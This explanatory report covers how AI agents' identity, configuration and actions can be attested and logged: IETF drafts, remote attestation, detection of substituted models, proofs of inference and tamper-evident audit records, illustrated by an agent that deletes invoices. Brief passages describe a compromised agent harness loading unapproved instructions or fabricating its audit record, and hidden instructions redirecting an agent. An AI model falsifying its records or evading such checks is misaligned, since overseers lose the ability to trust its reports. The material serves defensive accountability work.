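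**Google** lets a company choose whose authority an agent uses. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), a consultancy's guide, describes an agent on Google's Agent Runtime that can call each set of tools either as the employee or as itself. In the example, the agent uses a token to act for the employee in one query and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate backend program sends emails after someone approves them. One task could therefore leave log entries under three identities, and an investigator who searched only for the employee would miss some of them.

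### Signed requests to public websites

An agent may also visit websites where neither it nor its user has an account. Web Bot Auth is an IETF effort to let bots identify themselves to websites. The bot's operator publishes a public key, the bot signs parts of each request, and the website checks the signature. The site could then tell a company's real agent from an impostor using its name. The signature identifies whoever controls the key, so it doesn't show the site which person sent the agent.

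WIMSE is developing its own way to sign web requests between programs. According to the IETF notes from the July meeting, the presenter said this method was not aligned with Web Bot Auth. An agent that calls both internal services and public websites may therefore need to support two schemes.

### Which proposals have the IETF's backing?

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is weak evidence of support. A working group may later adopt a draft, which means the group has agreed to develop it. After a last call for comments and further review, the draft can become a published standard.

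*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth instead of inventing a new protocol. WIMSE adopted the draft as its main document on agents between July and September 2026. The draft has authors from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among other companies, so there is a fair chance that large products will follow it.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
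|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Put a person and an actor in one token | Published standard |
| WIMSE workload credentials | Tie a program's identity to a key | Adopted; in last call in July 2026 |
| WIMSE proof tokens | Prove possession of the key for each request | Adopted; authors aimed to finish by November 2026 |
| WIMSE agent document (Kasselman and colleagues) | Combine existing standards for agents | Adopted by September 2026 |
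| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Represent actors consistently | Individual draft |
| PEDIGREE (Rampalli) | Record each handover between agents | Individual draft in July 2026 |
| Cross-organisation requirements (Reece) | Define what delegation between companies needs | Individual draft |

The OAuth group has also adopted a document on carrying identity from one domain to another. It had reached last call by November 2025 (IETF, 2025), so some of the work on identity across company boundaries is further along than Reece's list of requirements might suggest.

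### One program or one running copy?

OAuth normally identifies a program by a client identifier. At the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on what such an identifier refers to. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent to do part of a task. The sub-agent might count as part of the same program, another running copy of it, or a separate program.

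Whether an identifier should name the agent product or the running copy depends on its use. A storage service can decide whether CodeHelper may delete buckets without knowing which copy is calling, and one identifier for the whole product is much easier to manage. But Alice's two sessions would share that identifier, so investigators could not use it to tell which session deleted the invoices. Another individual draft submitted to the IETF would let each running copy present its own signed identity as the actor token in a token exchange. Services could then keep using the shared identifier for permissions, and investigators could use the separate identities to tell the copies apart.

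People in the WIMSE group also disagree about whether an agent is a workload. At the July meeting, one participant opposed adopting the agent document at that stage, saying it mixed up definitions. Another doubted that every agent qualifies as a workload and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a shared secret should count. CodeHelper on Alice's laptop is a difficult case because it runs outside the managed platforms that usually check a program and issue its identity. Steele's log entry avoids the question by recording the product and the session in separate fields.

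## Can anyone prove which model, instructions and tools an agent was running?

Alice's colleague could have learned from a log entry like Steele's that CodeHelper's tidying session deleted the invoices. To find out why, they would need to know what that session was running, which they couldn't learn from the agent's identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model.

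### A manifest for one session

A company can record a configuration in a manifest, a file that lists its parts:

| Part | What to record | How it might change between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version | The provider puts a different model behind the same name |
| Standing instructions | A hash of the file | Someone edits a line |
| Tools | Names, versions and hashes | A tool on someone else's server gets an update |
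| Permissions | What the agent may do, and where | An administrator widens a role |
| Memory | A hash of the notes saved from earlier sessions | The agent adds a note |
| Harness | The version and settings | The program updates itself overnight |

CodeHelper's manifest for Tuesday might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
{
  "model": "model-4.2",
  "instructions": "sha256:c25f...",
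  "tools": {
    "shell": "2.0.4, sha256:18aa...",
    "cloud-storage": "1.8.2, sha256:b09e..."
  },
  "permissions": ["list-buckets", "delete-buckets"],
  "memory": "sha256:e3d0...",
  "harness": "codehelper 3.1.0"
}
```

Suppose Alice's employer had edited one instruction that morning. Hashing each day's manifest would give very different results:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ask before deleting any storage" | "Ask before deleting any database" |
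| Hash of the instructions | `71c4...` | `c25f...` |
| Other lines of the manifest | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hash of the whole manifest | `4ab7...` | `90d1...` |

The harness could put the second hash in the cloud log, in a custom field like Steele's, and in the message of the billing commit:

```
Agent-Config: sha256:90d1...
```

The hash shows that something changed since Monday, but not what. To find out, the colleague would have to compare the two manifests, see that only the instructions differed, and then compare the two instruction files, so the company has to keep every version of these files. It also needs fixed rules for spacing and the order of items in a manifest, or two manifests with the same contents could have different hashes. Alice's two sessions could have the same hash, so each entry still needs a session identifier.

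Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends saving and hashing the configuration for every run, so that a team whose agent "worked last week" can look up what changed. But the agent software writes this record itself, so a compromised harness could list the approved instructions and load others.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check this account against evidence from the machine. The IETF's standard description is called RATS, short for Remote Attestation Procedures. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applies it to agents. For the tidying session, it could work like this:

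1. Alice's laptop (the *attester*) hashes each program before running it and passes the hash to a security chip. When the session starts, it does the same with the manifest.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value already in one of its registers: `new value = hash(old value, new hash)`. The final value depends on every item and on their order.
3. A *verifier*, run by Alice's employer, sends the laptop a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
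4. The chip signs the register values and the nonce with a key that never leaves it. The signed result is the *evidence*.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the registers with *reference values* for the approved software. It relies on *endorsements*, which are the chip maker's statements about the chip and its keys.
6. The verifier sends its conclusion to the storage service (the *relying party*), which decides whether to let the session delete buckets.

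The nonce prevents replay. For example, a compromised laptop could save Monday's evidence, load different instructions on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. The old signature would still be valid, but it would not cover Tuesday's nonce.

Sokolov tried this with a software imitation of a security chip. The chip's signature also covered a hash of the agent's recorded outcome, so nobody could attach the evidence to a different action.

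| Test | Verifier's result |
|---|---|
| Approved state, new nonce | Accepted |
| Different value in the register for the model | Mismatch with the reference value |
| Old evidence sent in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| Forged outcome attached to genuine evidence | Rejected |

This small test, with one run of each case, showed that the steps fit together but not that they would withstand an attack. The model's register contained a stand-in value instead of a hash of a real model, and the test used an imitation chip, which can't protect a key from whoever controls the computer.

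A company could also check the configuration against approved values, which requires no special hardware. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a monitor that checks the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions before an agent runs, and refuses any mismatch. This would catch the edited instruction. But the monitor runs in the same process as the agent and produces no signed report, so an outsider would have to trust the company's account of the result. It also checks only once, when a request first arrives, so it could miss a later change.

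An attestation covers only the software it measures. In Steele's demonstration, App Attest covered the program that detected agents but not the agents' own configurations.

### What protected hardware adds

A security chip records what a computer loaded, but it doesn't stop the computer's owner from altering a program already running. Protected hardware, usually called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works for AI models. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host's operating system never has, and detects tampering. Nvidia's chips extend this protection to the model and data on the GPU. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a customer can check before sending any data.

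*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that covers most of a manifest in this way. Omega's report includes measurements of the agent's code, the model, the policy the agent ran under, the user's input and the result, along with a nonce. To keep the checks fast, Omega measures the large, stable parts once and adds only the new parts for each request.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a narrower design that measures only a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's behaviour. The developer's agent loads later, so the measurement doesn't cover it. A customer could therefore confirm that the approved guardrail was in place while knowing little about the agent it screens.

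Proving what CodeHelper was running would require evidence from two places, because its harness runs on Alice's laptop and its model runs on the provider's servers. Evidence from the laptop can prove which instructions the harness loaded and which model it requested, but not which model the provider actually ran.

### When the customer sees only a model name

For most customers of closed models, the only evidence of what the provider ran is a model name in the reply. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic also signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google attaches signatures to Gemini's reasoning and tool calls. These signatures let the provider recognise its own output when a customer sends it back in a later request, but they don't prove to an outside investigator which model version produced it.

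Providers also change their systems without announcing it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses where customers can reach a model). They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are public. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others declined to give details. The test can't distinguish between a new model, new instructions and new hardware as the cause of a change.

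Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned such probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore introduces a test that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, so even a tiny change to the model can change which word it produces. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

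### Tests for a substituted model

A provider could also save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. Researchers have tried to detect this by comparing an endpoint's answers with those of the advertised model.

| Study | Test | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Recognise a compressed copy of a model by its writing | 1,000 test answers per model version | About 50%, the same as guessing |
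| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Match answers to a model's "fingerprint" | Six endpoints with known models, 100 queries each | 3% false alarms, 5% missed |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Compare the spread of answers with the official model's | The same endpoints, 600 requests | 4.7% false alarms, 18.7% missed |
| *API-TAIL*, 2026 | Count answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give | 26 honest endpoints, 200 requests per audit | At most 6.9% false alarms; misses vary widely |

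*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also shows two ways a provider could escape detection. When the provider sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed model, a test that compared the spread of answers did no better than chance. A provider could instead recognise well-known test questions and use the real model for those.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint test. At two of the resellers, for example, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4, a much smaller open model. At the false-alarm rate in the table, fewer than one of 24 endpoints serving the advertised model should fail, so test error alone is unlikely to explain the failures. These resellers were unofficial, so the results don't show how often official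 providers substitute models.

Passing the fingerprint test doesn't prove that a service matches the official one either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Either the test missed a substituted model or the services differed from the official one in some other way.

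An honest provider can also appear to be substituting models, because providers choose how much randomness to allow, discourage repetition and add default instructions, usually without documenting this. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these differences. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still far too unlikely. When a provider used a different model for 10% of answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

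The same study tested an adapted version of an earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), with the same allowance for honest variation. The adapted version detected none of the 10% substitutions.

API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so only the provider could use it on a closed model. None of these tests would settle Alice's case, because they assess many answers together and the colleague wants to know which model produced one instruction to delete a bucket.

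### Protected hardware or mathematical proof?

A cooperating provider can produce evidence about a single answer by running the model on protected hardware or by supplying a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof shows this without revealing anything else, including the model's weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights generate the answer from the prompt. A verifier can use random checks to test the proof without repeating the whole calculation. For example, suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. For tables with n rows and n columns, this takes roughly n² steps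 instead of the n³ of ordinary multiplication, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. Real systems use more elaborate checks that work even if the verifier has only the commitment.

| | Protected hardware | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Which measured software and model the machine loaded | That the committed model produced this output from this prompt |
| What a customer must trust | The chip makers and the verifier | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
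| Measured cost | About 1–3% of throughput when well tuned, much more otherwise | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the original computation |
| Largest model in these tests | 397 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |

The performance loss from hardware protection depends heavily on the set-up. Asad and Grunseid, whose company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in the technology, measured a loss of about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia B200 chips. With standard software, the loss was 30–40% in some configurations, largely because every command to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. They did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack or measure the overhead of attestation itself.

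*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on an older chip. Protected mode produced 15% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% fewer with a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss when their server handled one request at a time, but under 3% with 64 at once. A busy provider could probably tolerate any of these losses.

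Proofs take far more computing time, but they have quickly become faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof costs about 6.4 cents and still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times for earlier systems.

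Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. It isn't zero-knowledge, so repeated proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights. The proof applies only to a version of the model rewritten to use only whole numbers, so a provider would have to serve that version to its customers. The rewritten model picks the same most likely token as the original in 86% of positions.

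Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, the 401-billion-parameter model in the table, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each proof checks only one token, and it doesn't cover random sampling. A later design for commercial services, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), has the provider publish a commitment that fixes the hidden weights. A customer could then confirm that Tuesday's answer came from the same weights as Monday's, which would expose an unannounced change of model. The customer would still rely on the provider's claim that those weights are "model-4.2".

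Some methods need less computation than a full proof but give weaker assurance. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in only a sample of a model's layers and reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof, but it assumes that different models' internal values can be told apart in practice.

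For Alice's deletion, a proof could cover the model and its input, which includes the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. It would not cover the tools' code or show that the harness carried out the model's answer faithfully. Protected hardware could cover both, but only if the harness ran inside it.

### Why the same manifest can lead to different actions

An investigator usually can't check a manifest by running the session again. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models over 100 prompts and never got exactly the same outputs, even with the randomness turned off. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) explain that a GPU handles several customers' requests together, which can slightly change each result, and that successive requests may go to different machines. A small difference early in a session can lead the agent to a different plan.

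A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence that the manifest is wrong. Sable avoids the problem by using exact arithmetic and a recorded random seed. *DiFR* describes a method for verifying outputs despite this variation. Sokolov's approach doesn't need a repeat because the signed evidence is tied to the recorded outcome, but it can't show that the model would produce the same outcome again.

Text that an agent reads during a task can also redirect it, as the hidden instructions did in the Copilot example. The manifest wouldn't show this, since it describes the session before the agent read the text. A proof of the model's output would still be valid, but the prompt it covers would include the text, so an investigator who had kept the prompt could find it.

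Approved software can also make a bad decision without any outside influence. In the original accident, nobody had tampered with CodeHelper, so attestation would have confirmed that it was running the employer's chosen configuration but would not have saved the invoices. The confirmation would still have helped by directing the investigation towards the employer's own instructions and permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well, by checking an agent's actions against limits derived from its authorised job. A limit such as "delete only resources tagged temporary" would have caught the deletion, but someone would have had to derive it from Alice's vague request.

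### What to log beside the manifest

The manifest covers only the start of a session, so the company also needs a record of each step. Darinor suggests most of the entries below. The model's reported name and the attestation result are useful additions.

| Entry | For the invoice deletion | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Session and step | `tidying-2e9f`, step 12 | When in the session it happened |
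| Manifest hash | `90d1...` | The configuration at the start |
| Hash and saved copy of the model's full input | `5be8...`, with the copy's address | What the agent had read by then |
| Model requested and model named in the reply | `model-4.2` for both | Whether the provider reported a different model |
| Tool call | Delete bucket `invoices` | Exactly what the agent did |
| The model's stated reasoning, if available | "No recent access, probably unused" | Why it may have done it |
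| Identity and permission | `codehelper` for `alice`, `delete-buckets` | Whose authority it used |
| Attestation result and nonce | Accepted at 14:31 | Whether a verifier had confirmed the configuration |

The saved input is the largest entry and often the most useful. If storage is limited, Darinor advises hashing everything and keeping full copies only of what would be hard to reconstruct, such as retrieved documents and memory. The company shouldn't rely on the provider's copy. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default but doesn't keep it for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

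The stated reasoning is less reliable evidence than the tool call, because a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. The harness also writes most of these entries, so they have the same weakness as its transcripts. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Sato, 2026) proposes that a separate, attested program generate and sign the audit record instead of the harness.

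## Who should keep the record of what an agent did?

Kühlewind and Birkholz want someone other than the agent to keep the record, because an agent's own account isn't proof for a third party, such as an insurer or a customer. They design their auditing architecture so that an auditor never has to trust the agent.

### What each party can see

The storage service's log is the best record of the deletion because the service carried the deletion out and CodeHelper could not edit the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz want every service to record each request as received, along with the identity of the agent that sent it.

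However, the service never received Alice's request, the employer's standing instructions or the steps by which CodeHelper decided the bucket was unused. That information has to come from the agent's side, although a separate recorder like Dai and colleagues' ledger can check parts of it.

| Part of the story | Best witness | What its record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | The program she typed it into | What the agent did next |
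| The instructions and the model's stated reasoning | The harness, or a recorder between the harness and the model | Whether the service carried out the action |
| Permission to delete buckets | The company's authorisation server | How the agent used the permission |
| The deletion | The storage service | Why the agent asked for it |

The company running a service may have a reason to keep a false record. If a fault in the storage system had destroyed the invoices, the cloud company would benefit from an entry attributing the loss to a customer's agent. In the architecture, the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part, so no single party controls the whole record.

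This works less well for the billing fix. Kühlewind and Birkholz expect tools such as a file system or a command line to keep records the same way an online service does. But on Alice's laptop, these tools run beside the agent, often with the same permissions, so a compromised agent might be able to alter their records. An outside company can witness the fix only when someone uploads the commit.

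### Four records of one deletion

The architecture has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- **Authorisation transition records** cover changes in permission, such as a first grant, an extra approval or a cancellation.
- **Delegation records** cover handovers of authority from one party to another, with any limits on its use.
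- **Action records** cover calls to tools and services.

Suppose that CodeHelper could at first only list buckets, that Alice approved deletions before she went into her meeting, and that CodeHelper then passed the job to BucketScout. In a simplified version of the draft's format, the records might look like this:

```
INTERACTION int-001                 14:02
trace:         trace-2e9f
parent:        none
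user:          alice
text:          "Tidy the company's cloud account"

AUTHORISATION TRANSITION auth-001   14:04
trace:         trace-2e9f
parent:        int-001
before:        list-buckets
after:         list-buckets, delete-buckets
trigger:       approval by alice

DELEGATION del-001                  14:30
trace:         trace-2e9f
parent:        auth-001
from:          codehelper
to:            bucketscout
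scope:         delete-buckets
expires:       14:40

ACTION act-001                      14:32
trace:         trace-2e9f
parent:        del-001
agent:         bucketscout
on behalf of:  alice
target:        storage service
operation:     delete bucket "invoices"
```

The shared trace identifier works like the one in a transaction token, but each record also identifies its parent, the record of the event that led to it. The colleague can follow these links back from the missing bucket. BucketScout deleted the invoices while its permission was still valid. CodeHelper had given it permission to delete any bucket, and Alice had approved deletions without limiting them to test data. Every step was authorised, so the fault lies in a vague request, a broad approval and how the agents interpreted both.

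The records would be even more useful in a dispute between companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket they can't cancel. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Without linked records from all three, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

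The colleague can also use the parent links to detect some missing records. If someone removed the delegation record, the action record would still refer to `del-001`, so the colleague would know that a record was missing. This doesn't work for the last record in a chain, because no later record refers to it. If BucketScout had deleted another bucket and nobody had written an action record, the other four records would look complete.

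How reliable the links are depends on how the identifiers are sent. The draft lets systems put them in an access token or in web request headers. The authorisation server signs the token, so an agent can't change an identifier inside it. Without further protection, an agent could write any identifier in a header, so a compromised CodeHelper could make the deletion look like part of the billing session.

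An investigator should also check who signed each action record, because the draft is inconsistent about who produces them. One passage assigns them to the agent, but another defines them as records made "at the boundary where the action took effect", which suggests that the service produces them. Unless the service produced `act-001`, the record is BucketScout's own account of the deletion, not independent evidence.

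### Proving that a log contains a record

Whoever holds these records could still rewrite them after the accident. A transparency log makes this detectable, usually by means of a hash tree. Suppose a log holds eight records and the sixth is `act-001`. The log's software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

```
                    root
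             /                \
        H1234                  H5678
       /     \                /     \
    H12       H34          H56       H78
    /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
  H1    H2  H3    H4     H5    H6  H7    H8
```

The log's operator signs the final hash, called the root, along with the number of records. To prove that the deletion record is in the tree, the operator gives the colleague three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The colleague already has the record and can calculate the rest:

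```
H6    = hash(the deletion record)
H56   = hash(H5, H6)
H5678 = hash(H56, H78)
root  = hash(H1234, H5678)
```

If the result matches the root, the record was in the tree when the operator signed the root. Changing one character of the record would change H6 and every hash above it. The colleague doesn't need to see the other seven records, which may belong to other companies.

Doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. With a million records, the proof needs about twenty hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. In a simple hash chain, the colleague would have to recalculate every entry between the deletion and the end of the log.

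### Catching a log that shows two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees. It might show Alice's employer one in which the sixth record is the deletion, and show the employer's insurer another in which the sixth record is harmless. Each would receive a valid proof for its own tree. They can catch the operator by comparing the signed roots, because two different roots for the same eight positions, both signed by the operator, prove that it presented two histories.

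The two observers may have looked at different times. Suppose the employer saved the root when the log had four records, and the insurer saved it when the log had eight. The employer's root is H1234. The operator must show that the first four records haven't changed, which it can do here by supplying H5678. Hashing H1234 and H5678 together should give the insurer's root. If the operator had changed the second record in the meantime, it could not find a value that produced the insurer's root. Other sizes of tree usually need a few more hashes.

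This protection works only if observers compare what they received. An operator can show an auditor an inconsistent history undetected until somebody compares roots, so Kühlewind and Birkholz go too far when they write that a log's receipt rules this out. Their security advice more cautiously recommends that companies worried about a compromised log register records with several logs and check that they agree.

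The IETF has standardised much of the process around such logs under the name SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define an architecture for publishing signed statements so that different companies' systems can work together. For the deletion, it could work like this:

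1. The storage service signs the action record, which becomes a *signed statement*.
2. A *transparency service* checks the statement against its *registration policy*, the rules on who may submit statements and of what kind.
3. The transparency service adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, which proves that the log contains it.
4. The storage service attaches the receipt. The result is a *transparent statement*, which the colleague can check later.

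SCITT was first developed for supply chains of software and other goods. Its architecture became a proposed standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a companion document on the interface for submitting statements and an individual draft on receipts for agent sessions. The companion document was still with the editors that summer. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a profile of SCITT for agents that would specify who may register audit records and in what format.

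### Authenticity, existence, completeness and truth

A record can pass every check so far and still mislead an investigator, because each check supports a different conclusion.

| Property | For the deletion record | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The storage service wrote it, and nobody has altered it since | A signature, ideally with remote attestation of the software that wrote it |
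| Existence | The record existed by 14:33 | A log receipt with a reliable time |
| Completeness | No other relevant record is missing | Comparison with records that someone else kept |
| Truth | BucketScout really deleted the bucket | Agreement between independent witnesses, and the state of the storage itself |

Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation for the first property and transparency logs for the second. A receipt shows when the log accepted a record, which may be long after the event. If Alice's laptop had been offline until the evening, a compromised harness would have had hours to fabricate a consistent account before registering it. The draft calls for systems to register important records before they leave the environment where the agent runs, or as soon as the network allows, which leaves less time for fabrication.

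Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because no log can prove that an unrecorded event did not happen. A hash tree protects only the records that enter it, so Zhao's two histories, one of which omits the invoice deletion, could each produce a valid tree.

Investigators can still find some omissions. If the storage service numbers its entries and number 43 is missing, someone has removed an entry or failed to supply it. The company can also compare Monday's list of buckets with Wednesday's. If the invoice bucket is gone and no record explains why, the records are incomplete.

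Comparing the agent's records with the service's, as in Zhao's email case, also reveals actions taken outside the approved route. If CodeHelper had used the key it found on the laptop instead of its delegated token, the storage service would have logged a deletion with no trace identifier, and the audit records would have contained no matching action.

All of these methods need at least one source that the suspect doesn't control. If an agent reads a confidential file on a laptop but doesn't send the contents anywhere, and the laptop keeps no other log, there may be nothing to compare the agent's log with.

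### Storage, secrets and collusion

Proofs take up far less storage than the material they refer to. A tree for a million records contains about two million hashes, or roughly 64 megabytes. If each record came with a saved model input of 100 kilobytes, the inputs would take up 100 gigabytes. Kühlewind and Birkholz reduce the load by letting action records refer to a tool's output by its hash and by requiring registration only for "consequential" records. But someone has to decide which records are consequential before the consequences appear. BucketScout deleted the invoices because they looked unused, so if it had judged its own actions, it might have classed the deletion as routine. A fixed rule, such as registering every deletion, would be safer.

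A more serious objection is that the record could expose secrets. When CodeHelper read Alice's cloud key from a file, the key probably became part of the model's input. A complete audit record would then contain a working key, and nobody could remove it from an append-only log without being detected. The draft proposes registering only a hash of the conversation and keeping the text elsewhere, under the company's control. It leaves detailed rules on redaction and retention for later documents.

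A hash doesn't always hide short text, though. Anyone who suspected that a record contained "delete bucket invoices" could hash that phrase and compare the result with the hash in the log. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps the value private. Even then, anyone who can read the log can tell that an interaction took place at a certain time.

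Shared identifiers also put privacy at risk. If an agent used one trace identifier at an airline, a clinic and a bank, the three could combine what they knew about its user. This particularly concerns Flanagan because requests to an agent can reveal a person's aims and constraints as well as their actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. A company could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a request leaves its network, and keep the key. Outside investigators would then need that company's cooperation, possibly in a dispute against it.

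The recorder and the agent may also collude, or one attacker may control both. This is most likely when they run in the same program, which the draft permits because it is simpler to set up. The draft offers two remedies, an independent recorder or registration with a transparency service. An independent recorder gives stronger protection here because its record can contradict a false account, while a transparency service would accept the false account, issue a genuine receipt for it and make any later correction detectable.

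Another option in the draft is for each agent to keep its own records and send copies to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust than an external store. It could still work well between a buyer and a seller, who have opposing interests and would each hold a copy of what the other sent. CodeHelper and BucketScout both work for Alice's employer, so exchanging records would add little.

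Alice's company could sensibly have the storage service and the authorisation server write their own records, and collect the harness's records in an account that neither the agents nor the engineers who run them can edit. Registering the hashes with an outside log would then protect the collected records from the company's own administrators, which would matter most if the company expected to show the records to a customer or a court.

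### The attempt to start an IETF working group

Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the Fraunhofer research institute SIT announced the first version of their draft on May 19, 2026. They also proposed a working group called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Under its draft charter, the group would produce an architecture, common record formats, extensions to existing protocols and deployment advice. It would not set auditing policies or compliance rules.

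Other participants quickly questioned its scope. Thomas Fossati wrote on a mailing list that it overlapped a lot with the groups working on WIMSE, OAuth, SCITT and remote attestation, which he considered both good and bad. He also asked whether AUDIT would invent new ways to identify agents. Kühlewind replied that it would not, and added a sentence to the charter saying so.

Sweeney asked for receipts that work without OAuth. Kühlewind agreed that the architecture should work with other authorisation methods, but thought that deciding how to combine delegation chains was outside the group's scope.

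Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject has enough support and a clear enough scope for a working group. The proponents, who by then included Pam Dingle of Microsoft, expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on July 6, and the entry in the request's public history gives no reason.

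The proponents published a revised architecture in September, and AUDIT had its session at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. Warren Kumari presented one of the three use cases, companies using agents to set up cloud resources, which is close to Alice's case. The session was due to end with questions to attendees about the proposal. A favourable response would not have been enough to create the group, because the IETF's steering group must first approve a charter.

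The September draft is still an individual proposal and expires in March 2027. Its field names are placeholders, so a company that adopts the four record types now will probably have to convert its records later.

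## How widely are these schemes used?

Reports on adoption often confuse whether a feature is available, whether people have switched it on, and whether anyone checks the result. GitHub offers commit signing to everyone, so a survey of features would count Alice's company as covered even if she had never set it up. If she had set it up, Ben could still merge her commits without looking at the signature badge.

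### What agent products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers read public documents, tried demos where possible and asked developers for corrections, but did not test how the agents behaved. They excluded products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but included Claude Code because it can do other work.

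| Practice | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that a website can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT agent) |

Users of these products can't always trace what happened either. Ten products show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

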